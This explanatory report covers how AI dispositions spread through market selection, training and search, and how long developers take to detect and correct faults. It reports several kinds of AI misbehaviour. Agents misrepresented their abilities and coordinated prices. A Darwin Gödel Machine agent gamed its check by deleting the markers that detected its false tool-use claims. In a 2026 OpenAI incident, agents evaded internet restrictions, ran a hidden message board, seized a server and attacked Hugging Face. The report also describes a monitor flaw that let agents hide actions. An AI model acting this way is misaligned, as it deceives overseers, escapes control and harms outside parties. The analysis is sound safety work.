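*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment in which agents could not adapt, so any systematic change had to come from selection or from how the researchers made new agents. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each round they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Nobody told them the rules of the market or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier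 rounds.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but every token of output cost one unit. Agents that ran out of money left the market. To replace each one, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation on that survivor's prompt.

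Both markets put agents under severe pressure at the start, when they answered 37% of problems correctly and used about 310 tokens per answer. At those rates, the average agent lost a little over 200 units per round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in about five rounds. To break even, an agent had to answer 80% of problems correctly in the market that fined errors, or use no more than 100 tokens per answer in the market that charged for tokens.

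The researchers ran each market ten times. In the market that fined errors, accuracy had risen to 94% by the last round, and average token use had risen to 443. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy had fallen to 10% and average token use to 160. The prompts that survived the fines contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those that survived the token charge included "You are a silent calculator".

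The token market did not reward wrong answers, but its charge on tokens removed accurate agents along with expensive ones, because agents that wrote out their working were more accurate and used more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. In the terms of the Price equation, growth and accuracy covaried negatively even though nobody priced accuracy. A market can therefore spread a bad disposition that no customer wants and no agent pursues, which fits Ramsey and Tao's title.

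A third condition had no payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with variations on randomly chosen prompts. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant with ten runs, but the researchers could not rule out that Claude tends to make prompts more careful when it rewrites them. If it does, about half of the improvement in the market that fined errors may have come from the rewriting. The token market is stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy there fell to 10% even though any bias from rewriting probably raised it. In eight of the ten token runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

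A round in this market has no fixed length in real time. A company that runs thousands of agents and automatically copies the prompts of the profitable ones could complete 25 rounds in a day. Selection among companies would take far longer, because five bad sales rarely bankrupt a company. Market selection may therefore be fastest inside a single firm, where it acts on prompts and products rather than whole businesses.

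The simulated market also had no customers who checked the answers. A real buyer would soon stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers expect more trouble in work that people cannot or do not check. Legal research and medical advice might be examples, since a short, confident answer can look as good as a careful one and cost less to produce.

### Competitors that adapt

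Other experiments let the competitors change during the contest. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* reports that in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou fine-tuned agents to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting, and the agents' harmful behaviour increased. Because the researchers changed the models' weights, the harmful behaviour could spread without any competitor failing. This resembles a firm retraining its chatbot after a rival wins over its customers.

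Agents can also adapt without training, by rewriting their own instructions or using written advice. Ying and colleagues, in *Evolving Deception* (2026), had agents bid for contracts and revise their system instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. In another 2026 study, Tian used a language model to write strategic advice for two agents in a market, and the agents used it to coordinate their prices.

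The model underlying the agents also affects the outcome. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the new agents. Cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no condition without selection, so they could not tell how much of the change came from how each model rewrote the strategies.

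### People in a simulated race

Firms adapt because people decide they should. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied such decisions with 338 participants recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other company. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a 100-unit prize, which players shared if they tied.

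Unsafe development carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% if the player had chosen it in every round.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices either.

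The rules may help explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90%, and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 50 + 9 = 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and earns 110.4 units, with a setback risk of only 10%, so the average payoff is about 99 units. A small amount of unsafe development was therefore very attractive, even in the treatment that looked most dangerous.

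An unplanned analysis by Fernández Domingos and Han found that the opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a player's next choice. When two players were level and one had chosen Safe in the previous round, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

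The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when first-round choices were left out (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the association was quite different and may even have been reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations rather than causal effects, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

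They then built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The four strategies were always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that started with either Safe or Unsafe and then copied the opponent's last move. When selection was fairly strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, starting with Unsafe and then copying did best, and at 90%, starting with Safe and then copying did best. In the model, a high enough risk can therefore favour caution, but only caution that ends when a rival chooses Unsafe.

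If company leaders respond to rivals as these participants did, a firm could copy a rival's shortcut in its next decision. But real leaders face regulators, employees and lawsuits, and have months to think. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI company can pass some of the harm on to other people, which gives it less reason to be careful.

### Revenue in 2025 and 2026

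The real market has shifted quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to the Business Times's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (August 2026). Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026).

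Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026 (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*, 2026). At that rate, revenue roughly triples in three months, because the fourth root of 80 is about 3. If OpenAI's revenue took seven or eight months to double, it grew by a factor of about 1.3 per quarter.

When growth factors differ this much, market selection can be nearly as strong as adaptation. If the two firms in the earlier example grew by factors of 1.3 and 3.0 instead of 1.5 and 2.0, market selection would raise the average trait from 0.40 to 0.48, an increase close to the 0.1 that each firm added by retraining. Market selection can therefore be fast, at least in a young market where many customers are buying for the first time.

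The revenue figures are too rough for a more precise estimate. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure far above the mid-August one (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Either OpenAI grew extraordinarily fast in six weeks or the two figures are for different things. A firm's share of revenue can also differ greatly from its share of conversations, because a business that runs coding agents all day may pay as much as thousands of people who chat with a model in the evening.

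Even exact figures would not show that customers switched because of the models' dispositions. They may have switched for better code, lower prices or a contract with their existing cloud provider. Computing capacity also matters. Amodei said Anthropic had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, and a firm that can't serve new customers will lose some of them whatever its model is like. Both firms also released several models during the period, so neither offered customers one fixed set of dispositions.

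Some dispositions affect sales more directly. A coding agent that follows instructions and admits when a test has failed is more useful than one that does neither, so part of what customers call quality may be disposition. To measure that part, a firm could randomly assign customers to versions of a model that differ mainly in disposition and see who stays. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update was such an experiment, and users came back more often to the version that turned out to be sycophantic. The result shows that changing a firm's product can affect how often people return to it, but it doesn't show how many would switch to a competitor.

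### Anthropic's pause pledge

Competition can also change a firm's rules for developing its models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing severe risks, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Under this version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

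This is a clearer case of adaptation than of market selection. No rival had replaced Anthropic, and Anthropic made the change in a quarter when its revenue was on pace to triple. Competition can evidently affect a firm's safety policy even when the firm isn't losing customers. Because the change makes Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals, it also resembles the strategies in Fernández Domingos and Han's model that copied an opponent's last move.

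Dropping a pledge changes a company's policy but does not by itself make its models more deceptive or flattering. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training in the summer of 2026, so a company can still stop without having promised to. But under the new policy, a harmful disposition discovered late in development is less certain to delay the next model when a competitor is close behind.

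## A mathematical comparison of selection, learning and search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model that predicts how fast selection or adaptation will go, which the Price equation doesn't do. It calculates how many generations a population of AI agents needs to adapt after their usual behaviour stops working. A generation can be any cycle in which people or agents copy and improve an AI model. The population may adapt only because better-suited agents spread, or its agents may also learn and pass on what they learned. They may also try out new versions of themselves and keep the best.

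### The cost of the wrong behaviour

Each agent in the model chooses between two actions, such as checking with its user before a risky step or going ahead without asking. In each generation only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for every agent. Agents that chose it leave m copies each, and the others leave none.

Agents with the same behaviour form a lineage. If checking succeeds with probability p and a fraction f of a lineage checks, the lineage grows by a factor of mf when checking succeeds and m(1 − f) when it fails. Its average logarithmic growth is

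log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The derivative with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero at f = p. If checking succeeds in 60% of generations, the lineage grows fastest when 60% of its agents check. A single agent would succeed more often by always checking, but a lineage in which every agent checked would die out the first time checking failed.

Lo and Zhao use the term growth regret for the growth a lineage loses when f differs from p:

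R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

This is a KL divergence, the measure Gao and colleagues used for the distance between a trained model and its starting point. Here it measures how far the agents' behavior is from what the environment rewards. Regret is zero only when f = p. Near that point, it is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between f and p, so halving the gap removes about three-quarters of the regret.

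### Three speeds of adaptation

In Lo and Zhao's worked case, the success rate of one action (here, checking) rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One agent in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that checks 60% of the time, while the rest still check 40%.

With selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour, but the adapted one grows faster. Its advantage per generation, Δ, equals the regret of the old behaviour:

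Δ = 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081.

Once the adapted lineage is common, the gap between the population's average behaviour and the best behaviour shrinks at a rate of Δ per generation. Regret depends on the square of the gap, so it shrinks at twice that rate.

With inherited learning, the other lineage also closes a fraction λ of its own gap in each generation, which multiplies the gap by 1 − λ. Regret then falls at a long-run rate of −2 log(1 − λ). Lo and Zhao set λ to 0.1.

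With search, each agent that is still adapting first generates n variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction, between 0 and ρ, of the gap. An evaluator keeps the best variant, and the agent then learns as before, starting from that variant. Search adds 2G to the rate, where G is the average of −log(1 − ρU) and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. For one variant and ρ = 0.5, G is 1 − log 2, or about 0.307.

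| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Value in the worked case | Average generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 2Δ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Selection and learning | −2 log(1 − λ) | 0.211 | 22 |
| Selection, learning and search | −2 log(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.824 | 6.2 |

The times come from 200,000 simulated histories. Learning has a higher long-run rate than selection when −2 log(1 − λ) is greater than 2Δ, which means

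λ > 1 − e^(−Δ).

The threshold here is about 0.078, so the worked case clears it only narrowly. Adding search to learning always helps, so in this case learning with search ranks first, learning alone second and selection last. Lo and Zhao prove that the average times follow the same order if the target for regret is strict enough.

Learning can reach a looser target, such as 1%, far sooner than selection even below the threshold. At λ = 0.05, it would take about 45 generations. But very slow learning can delay adaptation. At λ = 0.01, the simulated populations took 223 generations, compared with 145 for populations that didn't learn. As the badly adapted agents improve, the adapted lineage loses its advantage and stops spreading. Something similar could happen in a market if a firm partly corrects a fault and so keeps customers who would otherwise have switched to a better product.

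### Why a rare type spreads slowly

In the long run, selection removes about 15% of the remaining regret per generation and learning removes about 19%. These rates are too close to explain why selection takes 145 generations and learning takes 22. Selection takes longer mostly because the adapted lineage is so rare at the start.

The odds that a randomly chosen agent belongs to the adapted lineage show why. They rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when checking succeeds and fall by the same factor when it fails. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by 0.405 in 60% of generations and falls by 0.405 in the other 40%. Its average change per generation is 0.081, which is Δ again, so a net rise of one 0.405 step takes five generations on average.

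To cut regret to 1%, the adapted lineage has to grow from one agent in 10,000 to about 90% of the population. That takes 29 net steps, or 145 generations. The lineage needs about 60 of those generations to reach even 1%. In the earlier example of a model learning to praise weak cover letters, the odds also rose by a factor of 1.5 per step, but without setbacks. Training of that kind would raise the odds by the same amount in 29 steps.

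With a starting share of one in six, the lineage needs only 10 net steps, or about 50 generations. Learning takes around 22 generations from either starting point, so selection takes a little over twice as long as learning, rather than more than six times as long. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds about 28 generations to the time selection takes. If no agent has the better behaviour, selection alone can never produce it.

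All these times are averages, and actual times vary widely by chance. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 59 generations when starting from one in 10,000 and 35 when starting from one in six.

For a new disposition in a large commercial chatbot, a starting share of one in six is more realistic, because a firm that serves a sixth of the market can release it to all its users at once. A disposition that begins in a small start-up's product would start with a smaller share.

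### How much additional search helps

Generating more variants speeds up adaptation, but with diminishing returns. In the worked case, the average time falls from 6.2 generations with one variant to 4.9 with two, 4.1 with five and 3.9 with ten. Even with unlimited variants, adaptation would take three generations, because no variant can close more than half of the gap.

If a single variant could close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), G would equal 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. This sum has no upper limit but grows very slowly, so 10,000 variants add only about 9.8 times as much to the rate as one variant does. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI, which reported using about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. Such a large search may still be worthwhile when speed matters more than cost.

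Testing also takes resources. If each variant takes 5% as many resources as a round of learning, agents in the worked case use the fewest resources to adapt when they generate five variants per generation. Five variants also let them adapt fastest if they have to test variants one after another and each test takes 5% as long as the learning. A developer with thousands of ideas and few ways to test them in parallel would gain little from more ideas.

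### Search towards the wrong target

So far, the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Agents approach that target exactly as fast as they would approach the right one, and having more variants still speeds them up. Their score improves throughout, but their true regret levels off above zero.

Suppose the best behaviour is still to check 60% of the time, but the evaluator's target is 70%. Agents that start at 40% pass 60% on the way to the target. Their true regret falls from 0.081 to almost zero, then rises to about 0.023. They pass the best point after about ten generations with learning alone, and after about three with one variant per generation. The pattern is the same as in over-optimisation, but search leaves less time to stop near the best point. The final agents are still better than the first ones, so a developer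 who compared only those two would see a real improvement and miss the better version in between.

An evaluator can also reward agents for removing the evidence of a fault. Lo and Zhao describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that repeatedly rewrites and tests coding agents. One of its agents was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools when it had not. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect these false claims.

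Selection can eventually correct a wrong target because, in the model, an agent's reproduction depends on what works, not on its score. The lineage that checks 60% of the time slowly outgrows the one that checks 70%, taking roughly 75 generations to grow from a sixth of the population to half. If the wrong target were 62% instead of 70%, this would take about 1,900 generations. A smaller error gives the better lineage a smaller advantage, so selection is particularly weak at correcting subtle faults.

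The remedy also requires at least one firm to keep the right behaviour in the meantime. If every firm trains on a similar faulty reward, or if the only firm with the right behaviour copies its more popular rivals, no better lineage is left to spread.

Above all, success in the market has to depend on the true goal. Lo and Zhao assume that it does, but users came back more often to the version of GPT-4o that flattered them. In such a market, selection and training both push AI systems towards the same wrong target, and nothing in Lo and Zhao's model would correct this. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* explores a related problem, in which people restore AI systems after failures and try to favour those that have helped them. If people cannot identify helpful systems with a minimum level of accuracy, selection does not favour any helpful behaviour, even when the systems cannot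 recover without human support.

### What the model leaves out

The model measures time in generations, which can differ greatly in length. In the worked case, selection takes 145 generations and learning with search takes 6.2, so learning with search would be slower only if its generations were more than about 23 times as long. Comparing them in days or months requires the actual cycle times of training, updates and markets.

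Lo and Zhao's model leaves out mutation, so selection in it can spread an existing behaviour but never create one. Developers constantly produce new behaviours, sometimes by accident. This would help selection when the better behaviour is missing at the start. The model also assumes that lineages are very large, but in a market with six firms, one bankruptcy or takeover could remove a disposition that had been doing well.

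Most markets are less harsh than the model's rule that unsuccessful agents leave no copies. A firm whose product fails in some situation usually loses only some of its customers. Smaller losses would usually give the better lineage a smaller advantage and slow selection down. The model also makes learning and search more reliable than they are in practice, because both always move towards the target. Real training sometimes moves a disposition in an unexpected direction, as it did when models trained on insecure code began to threaten people.

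Learning also closes the same fraction of the gap however long the agents have held their current behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* instead assumes that an agent keeps a running count of what its environment has rewarded. Under this assumption, an agent that has earned 99 rewards for following a rule and one for breaking it breaks the rule 1% of the time. If every later reward is for breaking the rule, the agent will break it half the time after 98 more rewards. With ten times as much past experience in the same proportions, it would need 980 more. An agent that closed a tenth of the gap at each step would break the rule half the time after seven steps with either history.

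Long experience only partly protects an agent from change. The agent with 100 past rewards already breaks the rule 10% of the time after ten new rewards. An agent that forgets old experience would change faster. These results are for an idealised learner, and the small neural networks in the same paper are weak evidence about commercial models.

The ranking of the mechanisms by speed is therefore more credible than the exact numbers. Even in a more realistic model, learning and search wouldn't have to wait for a rare type to spread. How much faster they are depends on values of λ, ρ and n that nobody has measured for AI products.

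### How much AI research agents already do

Lo and Zhao call learning with search "agent-directed evolution" because the agents decide how many variants to generate. But their formula gives the same rate whoever makes that decision. If a company's staff tell agents how many variants to try, the company gets the speed of search without giving the agents control over the number, so the speed-up can come before full automation.

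Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates AI's role in its research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at this level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. None of the measured work had reached AL5.

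Anthropic compiled these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rise is too large to dismiss as a rating error, but the share of tasks Claude leads doesn't measure speed. Claude could lead a quarter of the work and still save little time if the remaining tasks held everything up.

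OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

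The best evidence on speed comes from an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities on well-defined tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times).

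METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Most of the gain came from researchers using models as assistants.

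Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Infobae adds that the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

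Published estimates have risen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Part of the increase comes from METR's new data on unreleased Anthropic models, so the rise in estimates doesn't show that the pace itself jumped within weeks.

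Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers, estimating in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions. Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, the company as a whole may only be about twice as productive. If agents did half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

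A faster pace also doesn't mean the process can keep accelerating by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs become inputs to its later development, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up progress even if human labour and training compute don't grow. AI has had feedback loops for a long time. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research 30% faster, but the next doubling requires 50% more research. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last (1.5/1.3), despite the feedback. If research became 60% faster instead, each doubling would take about 6% less time. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

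These figures are all about capabilities, not how quickly dispositions change. This matters most if the evaluator has the wrong target, because search will then improve whatever the tests measure and may worsen what they miss. People at Anthropic still supervise the search, but they see very little of it directly. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people.

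## How long detection and correction take

Anthropic's software flags 100,000 transcripts each week, 50 of which should reach a person. If it chose those 50 at random, a fault that appeared in 10 of the 100,000 each week would reach someone about once in four years. Because the software looks for the worst cases, a fault should surface much sooner if the software can detect it, but could otherwise go unseen for a very long time.

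Correcting a problem starts with noticing it, followed by diagnosis, decision and repair. Most of the published times for these stages come from OpenAI's security incidents in 2026, and they range from seconds to months.

### The stages of correction

If a chatbot begins to praise weak cover letters more often, someone first has to notice. Engineers then have to find out whether the cause is a new reward signal, a changed system prompt or the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Managers have to decide whether the fault justifies withdrawing an update that customers like. Then the engineers can repair it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* divides the work similarly into "detection and triage" and "investigation, mitigation, and response", and adds a stage for external reporting.

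A developer can contain a fault before understanding it, as OpenAI did when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt before rolling the model back. But containment is only part of correction, because stopping a model prevents further harm from it without removing the disposition from its weights. The disposition may return if the developer resumes from the same checkpoint.

How long noticing takes depends on how often developers test and how good the tests are. If a developer tests every I days, each test catches the fault with probability p, and the fault begins at a random time between two tests, the average wait is

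I(1/p − 1/2).

If a test runs every I days and catches a fault with probability p, the first test comes an average of I/2 days after the fault begins, and detection takes another 1/p − 1 tests on average. A weekly test that catches the fault half the time therefore takes 10.5 days, and a daily test that catches it a tenth of the time takes 9.5, so frequent weak tests can match occasional strong ones. This holds only if each test has an independent chance of catching the fault. If a test doesn't cover the fault, p is zero and repeating the test doesn't help. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, when it had no pre-release test for sycophancy.

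### How developers look for faults

Developers can notice a fault earliest by testing during training. A reward hack can spread within hours, so they need to schedule these tests by training step rather than by the week. Evaluations before release can still catch a fault before it reaches customers.

*Deployment corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to AI incidents, deals with dangerous models that get past those evaluations. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened while models were still being trained or tested, so developers now need to monitor even models they don't plan to release.

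OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company changed its monitoring that summer. The earlier monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

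OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A separate tool then halts the model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If everything works, the sequence takes just over an hour.

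The two half-hours are goals, and OpenAI has not published how often it meets them. The time is also counted only from when the system flags something. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

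Audits can find faults that no monitor has flagged. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and to conceal this. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about this training, to look for concerning behaviour and explain it. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. All four had a reason to be suspicious, which a developer may not have when a new model seems normal.

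### From the first sign to shutdown at OpenAI

Readers can work out a correction delay almost day by day from OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. The trouble had begun two months earlier.

On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to get around its internet restrictions. On 12 May, another agent left a message on a shared internal server, which became an unauthorised message board for agents. An internal team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May.

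A security alert followed on 27 June. Staff traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the server. Staff took the server offline the same day and made further repairs on 6 July. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

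According to Hugging Face's own report, which Dubach draws on in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign began on 9 July and involved about 17,600 actions. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later, on 13 July, and announced the attack on 16 July.

OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). A separate alert on 19 July set off an internal investigation. When OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, they learned that the company had already cancelled them, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

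OpenAI stopped the evaluation that day and disclosed its role on 21 July. On 25 July, it ended all training of the main model involved. Four days later, it found that another checkpoint from the same family was still in use and shut it down.

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents, and about 60 days from the first internal sighting to end the model's training. Technical work took little of that time. Staff took the compromised server offline on the day they understood what had happened to it. The longer delays came from incomplete diagnosis and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights these missed chances, and OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

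The repairs of early July also show why adding up the time each stage takes can underestimate the delay. Staff closed the route that the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for such routes. When a repair fails, the sequence starts again. If each round of correction takes ten days and has a 50% chance of working, correction takes 20 days on average.

Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, the on-call team would have had to show that the June alert was a false alarm to let the evaluation continue, which might have changed the outcome. Changing the default could save more time than a faster shutdown tool, because even a tool that works in 35 seconds helps only after someone decides to use it.

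### Discovery and disclosure in other incidents

Developers often discover an incident well before outsiders hear of it. The following table keeps the two dates apart.

| Incident in 2026 | Start | Developer's discovery | Outsiders informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches during Anthropic's tests | From April | – | 30 July |
| Incident involving Google's Gemini | May | – | Confirmed in September |
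| Message board used by OpenAI's agents | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
| Agent's access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | – | US government told 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Internet access during OpenAI training | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic, whose tests had been misconfigured. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the date of the September incident, and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses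 internet curbs* (September 2026) covers its disclosure.

Where the table has no discovery date, the time until disclosure is only an upper limit on how long discovery took. The government was notified twelve weeks after the Medicare portal was accessed. Someone at the developer may have known for most of that time or for only a few days, so the delay could be due to slow reporting or slow detection, which need different remedies.

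Outsiders took about 12 weeks or longer to find out in four of the six cases, and within about five days in the other two. Hugging Face could detect the attack itself and had a reason to tell its customers, so the public didn't depend on OpenAI to learn of it. By September, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and was under close scrutiny. Flattery would rarely have a victim like Hugging Face, because the people it affects may enjoy it and have no records to compare.

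Six cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the table omits incidents that nobody has found or disclosed. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and, as a result, informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Delays in the public cases may therefore be shorter than delays in general.

These incidents also may not reflect a disposition that selection produced. A misconfigured test, a task with no honest solution or a missing safeguard can lead to one harmful act without changing how a model generally behaves. The incidents are useful here because their dates are known, which is rare for changes in disposition.

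### Decisions to stop

Stopping costs money and time, and the alarm may be false. If q is the probability that the problem is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent and K the cost of a pause, stopping is worthwhile when qH is greater than K, or

q > K/H.

If the harm is 100 times the cost of a pause, a developer should stop even when it thinks the alarm is 99% likely to be false. A manager knows roughly what a lost week of training costs but can only guess at the harm a pause would prevent, and so may give the cost too much weight.

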